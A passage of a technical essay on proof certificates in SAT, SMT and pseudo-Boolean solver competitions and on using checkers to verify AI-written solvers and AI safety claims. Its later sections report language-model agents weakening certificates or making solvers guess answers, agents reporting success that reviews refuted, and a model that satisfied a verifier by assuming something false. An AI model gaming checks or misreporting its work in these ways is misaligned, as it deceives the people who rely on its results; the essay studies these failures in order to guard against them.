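Certificates were optional for the results above, but the Main track of the SAT Competition requires them. An "unsatisfiable" answer scores nothing there unless its certificate passes a checker. The competition, or a variant of it, has run every year since 2002 and compares solvers on several hundred formulas. Other tracks and other competitions require less evidence, which allows a rough comparison with the Main track.

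### How certificates became compulsory

In 2013 the SAT Competition added certified "unsatisfiable" tracks alongside its ordinary ones. As an example of the errors these tracks should prevent, *SAT Competition 2013* (Balint, Belov and colleagues, 2013) lists eight formulas about the Arcfour cipher that a buggy solver reported as "unsatisfiable", each within about 1.5 seconds. No other solver had solved any of the eight, so comparing answers wouldn't have exposed the bug.

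Developers could still avoid certificates by entering only the ordinary tracks. Lingeling won the ordinary track for formulas from applications but doesn't appear among the top three in the certified track, which Glucose won with 94 certified answers. The 2013 rules allowed several certificate formats, but every entrant chose a format based on RUP, so the organizers accepted only DRAT in 2014, as SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) explains.

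The requirement then moved into the Main track. According to Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017), in *SAT Competition 2016*, an "unsatisfiable" answer in the 2016 Main track counted only if DRAT-trim accepted its certificate. Solvers without certificates could enter a No-Limits track, which also admitted closed-source programs and combinations of other people's solvers. The rules of SAT Competition (2018) also required certificates in the Main track, although the wording of SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) suggests that 2020 was the first year every entrant needed them.

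### When a certificate fails

*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports 64 submissions to the Main track, counting different configurations of the same solver separately. Eight had asked to compete only in the No-Limits track. The organizers moved four more there for writing invalid certificates, and disqualified six whose assignments didn't satisfy the formula. More submissions therefore failed on satisfiable answers than on unsatisfiable ones, even though satisfiable answers are easier to check.

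In the 2020 competition, DRAT-trim had 45,000 seconds for each certificate, nine times the solver's own limit. The verified checker cake_lpr then checked the LRAT file that DRAT-trim produced. cake_lpr never rejected a certificate that DRAT-trim had accepted, but it sometimes ran out of resources. The answer still counted in those cases, so a few of the results depend on DRAT-trim alone, which is unverified.

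By 2024 the penalty was harsher. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) lists an incorrect certificate, like an incorrect assignment, as grounds for disqualification. If the checker runs out of time, the solver stays in the competition but the formula counts as unsolved. The ranking adds up running times and counts each unsolved formula as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit.

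The checkers found no wrong certificates that year. They did run out of time on 44:

| Checker | Timeouts | Formulas affected |
|---|---|---|
| GRAT | 2 | 1 |
| DPR-trim | 17 | 10 |
| VeriPB | 25 | 25 |

A single bad certificate can disqualify an entry, so developers have a strong reason to run the checkers themselves before they submit. A clean result in the competition is therefore weak evidence of how often solvers under development go wrong.

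The 2026 rules keep this arrangement. Entrants choose one of three checkers, DPR-trim, GRAT or VeriPB. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* states that a solver is disqualified if the checker its developers chose finds a certificate incorrect. The checkers support different proof rules, so developers can choose VeriPB if they want its dominance rule, or a simpler tool if they need only ordinary DRAT.

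A separate Experimental track is for solvers that use techniques no certificate format supports yet. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers win an award only if they "outperform any of the top three solvers" of the Main track. Solvers written or tuned by AI compete in their own sub-tracks under the same certificate rules.

### What the ranking leaves out

Once a certificate passes, the time it took to check does not affect the solver's score, so a solver whose certificates take ten hours to check can rank as high as one whose certificates take ten minutes.

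This favours Kissat, the solver behind many recent winners, over CaDiCaL, which comes from the same group. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) write that CaDiCaL still falls behind Kissat unless checking is counted, and that it takes much less time in total to produce and check certificates with CaDiCaL. This is probably because CaDiCaL writes LRAT directly.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking takes roughly as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT. The organizers asked entrants whether to add a track that scores solving and checking time together. That ranking would be more useful to someone who intends to check every answer.

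Memory has also become a constraint. The 2025 competition moved to machines with 30 GB of memory per run, down from 128 GB. Several runs crashed at about 20 GB, some while reading huge formulas and others while checking big certificates.

### Parallel solvers

The 2026 Parallel track requires a satisfying assignment for "satisfiable" answers but no certificate for "unsatisfiable" ones. Froleyks and colleagues discussed the same exemption in 2020, writing that certificates would be desirable but that nobody had a good way to produce them efficiently with parallel solvers. That reason is weaker now because real-time checking and PalRUP, neither of which was available in 2020, both address the problem.

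The exemption makes wrong answers from parallel solvers harder to find. In 2020 the organizers disqualified three of the 14 configurations in the Parallel track for wrong answers. This count includes only configurations whose errors were exposed by an invalid assignment or another solver's result.

### SMT solvers

*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) lists five tracks, none of them for proofs. The list does not include the exhibition track that the competition introduced in 2022.

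The organizers compare each answer with the known status of the problem. If the status is unknown, they treat the answer as correct. If two solvers with no recorded errors disagree on such a problem, the organizers remove the problem from the results, and neither solver loses points. A false "unsatisfiable" answer to a problem that no other solver can solve therefore earns a point.

In one track, solvers produce an unsatisfiable core, which other solvers then check. The core is accepted if more of them answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable", ignoring any that time out. A satisfiable set can therefore be accepted as a core if one solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" and the rest time out. The organizers reduce this risk by using only solvers with no known errors in the relevant division, but the test is still weaker than checking a proof.

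The penalty for errors is milder too. In the overall ranking, a solver that solves every problem in a division gets a score of 1 for it, before the organizers weight the division by size. A solver with any error gets −2. If p is the chance of an error, a solver that can answer everything expects

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−2) = 1 − 3p,

which is positive whenever p is below one third. Winterer and colleagues make this calculation themselves and defend the penalty as a compromise between reliability and the risk of stifling innovation. (Within a division, the ranking is stricter, since fewer errors always beat more solved problems.) The SAT Competition doesn't have to strike this balance in its Main track, because a certificate lets the organizers accept an unfamiliar technique without having to guess how reliable it is.

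### Certified and uncertified solvers side by side

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition is for solvers that handle linear inequalities over 0-1 variables, which VeriPB also checks. For some problems, solvers only have to decide whether a solution exists, and for others they have to find the best one. The competition's results page, *PB'25 competition* (2025), warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer "is not reliable", because the only test is whether another solver has found a solution. The same applies to a claim that a solution is optimal.

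The competition also has certified tracks, in which VeriPB and the verified checker CakePB check each certificate. Several solvers ran with and without certificates on the same problems, so the results in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) slides give a fairly direct measure of the overhead. In the table, "confirmed" means that a checker accepted the solution or the certificate.

| Solver | Problems | Solved without certificates | Solved with certificates | Of these, confirmed |
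|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat | 492 decision | 393 | 392 | 387 |
| Exact | 492 decision | 359 | 362 | 356 |
| RoundingSat | 585 optimization | 321 | 318 | 317 |
| Exact | 585 optimization | 311 | 297 | 262 |
| HitPBO | 585 optimization | 308 | 248 | 234 |

The RoundingSat rows are for its best certified configuration on each kind of problem. Writing certificates barely affected its results, and the checkers confirmed nearly all its answers within their five-hour limit. Exact did slightly better with certificates on the decision problems, probably because of noise or different settings. HitPBO solved a fifth fewer problems with certificates, though its certified version may also differ in other ways. The effect of certificates on performance seems to depend heavily on the solver, and perhaps on how much work its developers have put into writing them.

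Local-PB won both main tracks overall but doesn't appear in the certified rankings. It solved 399 decision problems and 369 optimization problems, while the best certified entries had 387 and 317 confirmed answers. The gap is small for decision problems, but a user who insists on certificates gives up about one in seven of the solved optimization problems.

The certificates also strained the organizers' machines. Solvers wrote more than 5 TB, but only 700 GB came from runs whose answers needed a certificate. Each of the ten machines handled 16 runs at once, and each run could write up to 50 MB a second, so the file server could have had to handle 8 GB a second. The organizers wrote a file system that compresses certificates in memory, which reduced the number of simultaneous runs on each machine from 16 to 13.

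Competitions in other fields are also moving toward certificates. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports that the organizers of the Model Counting Competition, whose solvers count satisfying assignments, plan to add certificates. In 2025, the software verification competition evaluated 18 tools that validate other tools' evidence, called witnesses. It also gave these validators 103 handcrafted witnesses, so that it tested the validators as well as the verifiers.

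### Has the rule slowed progress?

Symmetry breaking is the best test case because it was successful before developers could certify it efficiently. In 2013 a solver that used the symmetry breaker BreakID won the ordinary track for hard combinatorial formulas. In 2016 another solver with BreakID produced no certificates, so the rule kept it out of the Main track and it could enter only No-Limits. Balyo and colleagues report that it won there "very decisively", solving 178 formulas to the runner-up's 162. They note that DRAT could already express symmetry breaking, but this solver didn't support it.

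By 2024 the solver BreakID-Kissat was competing in the Main track. It came second on satisfiable formulas, solving one fewer than the winner, but missed the top three on unsatisfiable ones. VeriPB's 25 timeouts that year may partly explain this. BreakID-Kissat's developers work on VeriPB, and the timeouts were on 25 different formulas, as one would expect if a single solver had used that checker.

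*Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* compares a new method of certifying symmetry breaking with the old one. For a symmetry that moves k of the n variables, the new method reduces checking time from order n² + nk² to order n. If n and k are both 1,000, that is a reduction from roughly a billion steps to a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

Developers also looked for kinds of symmetry breaking that are easier to certify. In *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) list three obstacles to using symmetry in leading solvers: speed, interference with the solver's own heuristics, and compatibility with proof logging. Their later method, in the SAT 2026 proceedings edited by Ignatiev and Szeider (2026), adds only clauses of one or two literals, simplifies the formula and then looks for new symmetries. It improved CaDiCaL's score on the 2025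 competition formulas by 22% and produced compact certificates.

In 2026 the Main track winner combined the tool satsuma with Kissat. SAtRes reports that the winner solved 276 formulas. So a technique that the rule had excluded in 2016 won under the same rule ten years later. The rule may have delayed the technique by a decade, but certification was only one of the obstacles, and the need for short certificates may have pushed developers toward a method that also works better for the solver. The competition results can't separate these explanations.

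Evidence from the No-Limits track suggests that the rule excludes little else. In 2020 the same solvers ranked highest in the No-Limits and Main tracks. In 2024 some No-Limits entrants had published their source code and produced correct certificates, and Heule and colleagues asked why they hadn't entered the Main track.

In 2024 a version of the parallel solver Mallob with real-time checking came third in the Parallel track, ahead of the unchecked version. But in 2026 the unchecked version won with 300 formulas solved, and the checked one did markedly worse.

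*Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes the two 2026 versions. Quick, the unchecked version, preprocesses the formula with Kissat's simplifications and satsuma's symmetry breaking, then searches mainly with Kissat. Safe, the checked version, uses CaDiCaL, and the paper mentions no such preprocessing for it. If Safe lacks these techniques because it has to certify its answers, developers could reduce this disadvantage of certification by making the techniques produce certificates.

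### Outside the competitions

The competition rule requires developers to build certificate support, but users can choose whether the solver writes certificates.

Proof assistants are the clearest case of routine certificate use. Lean's `bv_decide` and Isabelle's replay of SMT proofs check every solver answer they use, whereas program verifiers generally don't.

Many other tools call a SAT solver thousands of times in a single run, often with only small changes to the formula. Balyo and colleagues give hardware model checking and SMT solving as examples. The competitions have a track for this kind of use but have run it without certificates, and in 2020 two of its six solvers gave wrong answers. A checker for such use has to keep up with a long series of related queries. The real-time method for changing formulas does this with a certificate format called LIDRUP, according to SAtRes' *TACAS'26*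 (2026).

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs the Parallel track on its machines, told the 2024 organizers that the time limits were too long for most AWS applications. They asked for limits of 1,000 seconds in the Parallel track and 200 seconds in the Cloud track, where solvers run on many machines. Users who can't wait 5,000 seconds for an answer are unlikely to wait 45,000 seconds for a check, so only LRAT or real-time checking looks practical for such uses.

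The same engineers said they spent most of their effort debugging submissions by hand. Few solvers returned "unknown" when they had no answer, as instructed, and some left files behind that corrupted the next job. For 2026, AWS planned to give developers a test suite in advance and disqualify solvers that fail it. Certificates don't replace this testing, because a solver that crashes or corrupts the next job produces no certificate to check.

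## AI systems as the untrusted searcher

A certificate checker works the same way whoever wrote the solver, so people can use it to check the answers of a solver that was written by an AI system and whose code nobody has read. Since 2025, researchers have had language models rewrite SAT solvers, write an SMT solver from scratch, and write checkers. Other researchers have produced certificates for claims about neural networks.

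### Agents that rewrite solvers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system in which two of Anthropic's Claude models repeatedly rewrite a SAT solver. The models started from the source code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition. In each cycle one model plans a change and the other edits the code. The new version then goes through three steps:

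1. It must compile, and run on 115 small formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer.
2. It runs on larger formulas with known answers. Each "satisfiable" answer needs a correct assignment, and each "unsatisfiable" answer needs a certificate that a DRAT checker accepts.
3. If it passes, it runs on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which takes about an hour on 800 processor nodes. The results go back to the models for the next cycle.

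Over 70 cycles, the system discarded four versions that failed the tests of their answers or certificates, 11 that crashed on some formulas and nine that were much slower than earlier versions. The best surviving version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, which the models had not seen, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. (The winner's official result was 327, on different hardware.) Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed the first two steps gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

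The checks mattered because some of the models' edits were bad shortcuts. In an early trial without fixed written rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight made the solver much slower. Some edits made the solver stop early and guess that the formula was satisfiable, and others weakened its certificates. Yu and colleagues say they had limited knowledge of solver internals, so they probably could not have caught every such mistake by reading the code.

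The measurements of speed have no equally strict check. A model can improve its score on a fixed set of formulas with changes that don't help on others. To discourage this, Yu and colleagues left the competition's score out of the feedback for the first 33 cycles. The result on the 2025 formulas is good evidence that the improvement was real.

*AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for a narrower task, improving the heuristics inside a SAT solver. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (Martins, 2026) reports on CoreForge, a MaxSAT solver that language models built from research papers instead of from an existing solver's code.

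The 2026 SAT Competition has sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. Their entrants compete for separate awards and can't win the regular prizes. Each track's usual rules still apply, so an AI-generated solver must produce certificates in the Main track but not in the Parallel track.

### A solver with no human-written code

SATLUTION's models began with some of the best solvers available. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) instead had an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a new SMT solver without any human-written code. The solver handles quantifier-free formulas with equality and uninterpreted functions, and uses CaDiCaL for the propositional search.

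The solver's first version couldn't handle "and", "or" and "not". A later one gave false "unsatisfiable" answers when a function took a truth value as its argument. The agent could correct such errors once it had a failing example, so Janota and Olšák had it write a fuzzer that compared the new solver's answers with those of an established solver. With 180 seconds per problem, the finished version solved 7,468 problems, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5.

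The agent also found a way to deal with a family of problems that is hard for this kind of solver. Each problem has a chain of statements such as

(x₁ = y₁ ∧ y₁ = x₂) ∨ (x₁ = z₁ ∧ z₁ = x₂),

and the formula also says that the first and last x differ. Both halves of the statement imply x₁ = x₂, but a standard solver can't use that equality because it doesn't occur in the formula. With n links in the chain, it has to refute 2ⁿ combinations. Janota and Olšák described the difficulty and asked for a remedy. The agent wrote a preprocessing step that works out which equalities follow from both halves and adds them to the formula, after which these problems take almost no time.

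Producing proofs was the hardest part. For each "unsatisfiable" answer, the solver writes a Lean file that lists the input's assertions as axioms and every theory lemma as a separate theorem. Lean's general-purpose tactic `grind` must prove each lemma, and `bv_decide` must then derive a contradiction. This succeeded for 285 of 4,169 problems, or about 7%. `grind` failed on 2,244 problems, and the rest exceeded a limit on time or other resources. Janota and Olšák found no false proofs, but the agent had trouble judging which steps to state explicitly. For the chain problems, they had to write an example proof for it to follow.

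The success rate is low partly because the file states each lemma without the chain of equalities behind it, so `grind` has to find that chain again, much as DRAT-trim has to search for hints. Janota and Olšák also say that Lean isn't well suited to this job. Another weakness of the design is that the solver itself writes the axioms. If its parser misreads the input, Lean may accept a correct refutation of a different problem, as happened with Sundance and its checker.

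### Checkers that no human read

Philipp's checkers, described in earlier sections, came from a system called a verification farm. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all its code and proofs. They also changed z3 and the answer-set solver clingo so that both write certificates. A human decides what to build and reads the specifications, but nobody reads the code or the proofs.

For each certificate format, the work goes as follows:

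1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle, which defines what a formula means and when a checker may accept a certificate. They prove in Isabelle that acceptance implies the claim, and export a slow checker from the same theory.
2. A human judges whether the specification says what was intended, while other agents look for counterexamples. The specification is then frozen, and the agents who implement it may not change it.
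3. Separate agents write a fast checker in Rust. Verus checks its proof against a copy of the specification that follows the Isabelle definitions line by line.
4. Another agent reruns every proof and test from a clean start before the farm accepts the work.

The human has to read about 5,100 lines of specifications, including the copies for Verus. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

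A false certificate has to get past both checkers, except on bit-vector queries, which have only one. Both proofs rely on the same specification, so a second checker doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification. The agents' mistakes may also be related, because almost all the agents used the same model and those that wrote the Rust checkers had read the Isabelle theories. Philipp suggests using a different family of models for one member of each pair.

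The method can extend beyond SAT and SMT, as in the work on the answer-set solver clingo. Suppose an answer-set program has two rules, "a if b" and "b if a". Making both facts true satisfies the rules, but it isn't a solution, because each fact is supported only by the other. Clingo's certificates therefore include a step that rules out sets of facts supported only by one another. In this example, the step lets the certificate add the clause ¬a. In 15,693 test runs, both checkers accepted 15,662 certificates, and writing the certificates made clingo about 16% slower.

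Philipp puts more weight on the mistakes the process caught than on the amount of code. One program checks that a query to z3 matches what Verus intended, using a formal description of Verus's intermediate language. That description failed four of six reviews by separate agents, although the program had reported complete success every time. The reviewers gave concrete counterexamples, including one in which a variable was bound by the wrong "for all", which changed the meaning of a statement. The fourth failed review found the symbol that two programs split up differently.

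The agents' own checks had also passed in the earlier cases of the bit-vector parser and the swapped exit calls. One comparison test compared no files because the file names were wrong. Philipp also tested the safeguards around the checkers, which are ordinary code, and found and fixed several gaps. As Philipp says, these episodes come from one project and can't show how often such mistakes occur. But they suggest that an agent's report on its own work is poor evidence, even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

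### Certificates about neural networks

In all these cases the certificate is about a formula or program that someone gave to a solver, but a certificate can also be about an AI system's own behavior. The usual claim is that a neural network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region. A solver searches the region for an input that violates the condition, and "unsatisfiable" means the region contains no such input.

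A network that recognizes handwritten digits might classify an image as a 7. The region might contain every image that differs from this one by at most a small amount in each pixel. A violation is an image in the region for which another digit scores at least as high as 7. Checking the claim takes nine queries, one for each other digit. Isac and colleagues split their digit problems this way for PICID, the verifier whose Farkas certificates an earlier section described.

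PICID handles networks built from neurons that compute max(z, 0) for some weighted sum z. CaDiCaL decides whether each z is positive or negative, and an arithmetic solver called Marabou looks for a contradiction between those choices and the claim. When Marabou finds one, PICID learns a clause that rules out the combination of choices responsible, which are those whose bounds have nonzero multipliers in the Farkas certificate. In the earlier toy example, the contradiction used only the choice for one neuron, so the solver learned that this neuron's z can't have that sign. The certificate's multipliers therefore also help speed up the search. On average, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou alone on unsatisfiable problems.

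PICID combines the steps from CaDiCaL and Marabou into one Alethe certificate, which Carcara checks. These are the results with 16 cores:

| Networks | Neurons | "Unsatisfiable" answers | Accepted | Accepted except for holes | Rejected | Check ran out of time or memory | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
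| Cersyve | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The acceptance rate of more than 99% given earlier covers only the certificates that Carcara finished checking. Carcara accepted certificates for 88% of all 598 "unsatisfiable" answers. This share is lower mostly because preprocessing alone settled 54 of them, without a certificate.

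PICID searches with rounded numbers but writes its certificates with exact ones, so a rounding error in the search shows up in the certificate as a hole or an invalid step. On one Cersyve problem, PICID returned "unsatisfiable" although Marabou had found a violation. The certificate had holes marking the cases where the error could have occurred.

An accepted certificate covers less than "verified neural network" might suggest. It doesn't cover images outside the region or establish whether the original image shows a 7. It assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds. For the collision-avoidance networks, it proves limits on the network's advice in certain situations, but doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. The conditions must also be linear equations and inequalities, and nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" in that form.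 PICID's largest networks are also tiny compared with a language model.

There is also a tradeoff here between solving more problems and proving the answers. NeuralSAT, which is faster than PICID, answered "unsatisfiable" on 135 of the collision-avoidance problems, compared with 110 for PICID. But NeuralSAT relies on approximations that are harder to justify, and only 58 of its answers ended up with an accepted proof, compared with 98 for PICID.

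### The argument from precedent

Some researchers want to extend this approach to powerful AI in general. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can stay in control of very capable AI only if it provably meets requirements that humans have set. AI can find the proofs itself, since checking a proof doesn't require trust in whoever found it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

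SAT solving is an encouraging precedent because people already rely on programs they can't follow and wouldn't trust without certificates. The argument from it has five premises:

1. Someone can state the claim exactly.
2. There are sound rules for what counts as evidence.
3. The searcher can write down its reasons cheaply.
4. The checker is small.
5. The user can afford a rejection.

If all five hold, a user can rely on an accepted answer without understanding how the searcher found it.

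SAT certificates are a stronger precedent for checking an AI's outputs than for certifying the AI itself. Each certificate covers only one answer. A proof that an AI system behaves well on every input is more like a correctness proof for the solver, which most SAT developers have avoided. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows either approach. For example, an AI could propose a plan or a simple control program, and the verifier could check only that proposal. A critic could object that people also want AI for conversation and open-ended work, where nobody could write a specification for each of its thousands of outputs.

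#### Stating the claim

The meaning of a CNF formula can be defined precisely in a few lines of Isabelle. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most have no comparable definition. A proof is about a mathematical model, and no existing model of the human body or of society is accurate enough to prove that a particular harm won't occur.

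Supporters don't need a model of everything. Dalrymple and colleagues allow models that include uncertainty, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Engineers already have good models in some areas. For example, a power grid controller has to keep voltages within limits, and the equations for this are well known. A safety specification only has to define what must not happen, which can be much simpler than describing good behavior.

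This seems right for machinery but much less convincing for people. If the model leaves something out, the certificate will still pass, just as it does when an encoder adds a wrong clause. Even the SMT-LIB standard, which concerns only mathematics and has many expert readers, contained errors that Philipp had to work around.

AI may make such errors easier to catch. SAtRes mentions a 2026 workshop talk by Fichte and colleagues about agents that reconstruct the model behind a plain CNF formula. A reviewer could compare the reconstruction with the intended question. But the reviewer would have to judge whether the reconstruction is correct, so the comparison helps find mistakes but doesn't prove that there are none.

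#### Rules for evidence

Once someone has fixed a world model and a specification, whether the AI meets the specification is a mathematical question, subject to the usual rules of proof, including those for probabilities. So the second premise holds wherever the first does. For vaguer claims, such as that a language model is honest, developers can only run tests.

The difference between a test and a proof grows when a searcher can keep trying. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad candidate in 1,000, and the results are independent. If an AI submits 1,000 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

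1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A sound checker never accepts a certificate for a wrong answer, however many candidates the AI submits. This is a strong reason to prefer certificates when the searcher is fast and its goals are uncertain.

Sound rules don't guarantee a short certificate, though. Networks like those PICID handles can encode any propositional formula. Unless NP equals coNP, some true claims about them therefore have no certificate of polynomial length in any format. Supporters can reply that engineers can choose to build systems that are easy to certify. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, propose to extract what a neural network has learned, turn it into ordinary code and prove the code correct. That would avoid reasoning about the network, but it requires an extraction method that works on much larger and less orderly networks than any in the table above.

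#### Writing down reasons

A CDCL solver already stores the clause that forced each literal, so CaDiCaL can write LRAT proofs with a slowdown of about 5%. A language model computes its answer through billions of multiplications without storing a similar record. An explanation it writes may not describe how it reached the answer.

But the searcher doesn't have to record its search. It can find an answer by any method and then write a proof separately, as mathematicians do. For example, AI systems found the 2026 algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Lean could check the results regardless of how they were found. SATLUTION's models explain their edits but don't prove them correct. Instead, the solvers they write supply a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) similarly lets a language model outline a proof and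 accepts a solver's contribution only with a valid certificate.

It is less clear how much effort AI needs to do this. LLM2SMT's agent got 7% of its proofs accepted, while Philipp's agents made clingo produce certificates that passed almost every time. The two projects used different models, formats and amounts of effort, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. But Philipp's result shows that the poor result in LLM2SMT wasn't a general limit on what agents can do.

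The reply works best when the AI's product is a theorem, a program or a plan. If the product is a trained network that will act in the world, the proof has to be about the network, and training doesn't produce such a proof.

#### The size of the checker

A SAT checker is valuable mainly because, unlike most safety measures, it can stay the same as solvers become more capable. The soundness theorem for an LRAT checker covers every possible certificate, including one written by an AI far more capable than its users and trying to deceive them.

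However, the checker grows as the subject gets more complex. In Philipp's farm, the specification a human has to read is 26 lines of Isabelle for LRAT, 489 for SMT, and 986 for the language Verus uses internally. Even then, the user must trust Verus's translation from Rust into that language. A world model would also be part of the trusted base. Dickson adds that a proof about a physical device is only useful if the device matches its description, and someone has to inspect the device to confirm that. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that tamper-resistant hardware could take over much of this, but the hardware's design and manufacture would then need the same scrutiny.

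A searcher that learns from the checker's verdict is also more likely to exploit the checker's errors than an ordinary solver is. An ordinary solver would trigger lrat-check's error with empty clauses only by accident, but an AI in training that triggered it once would be rewarded and learn to do it again. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, an earlier system for generating verified code, whose model learned to satisfy the verifier by assuming something false. Philipp proposes using verified checkers to reward coding agents, because an agent can't earn rewards from a solver's mistakes if the checker catches them. The agent could still exploit a weak specification.

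#### Affording a rejection

When a SAT certificate fails, the user has lost some computing time and can try another solver. SATLUTION could discard a third of its versions and still improve. Even under the harshest penalty in the field, which the SAT Competition imposes for a wrong certificate, a team only loses its place in that year's ranking.

Some uses of AI also have a safe fallback. A mathematician can discard a proof that fails, and a company can keep running its old code until a replacement passes. A plant operator can keep a simple, well-tested controller and switch to the AI's plan only when it comes with a certificate. Supporters of this approach could reasonably begin with cases where the potential harm is large and a safe alternative exists.

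Elsewhere a rejection may be unsafe. A driving system in the middle of a junction can't just decline to act, so it needs a fallback that is also safe. Companies may also lose customers to competitors who don't wait for certificates. Users of SAT and SMT solvers face far less pressure, yet many, including most program verifiers, still don't check certificates. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that won't run a program without the required proof. That would take the choice away from individual companies, but governments or chipmakers would first have to agree to impose it.
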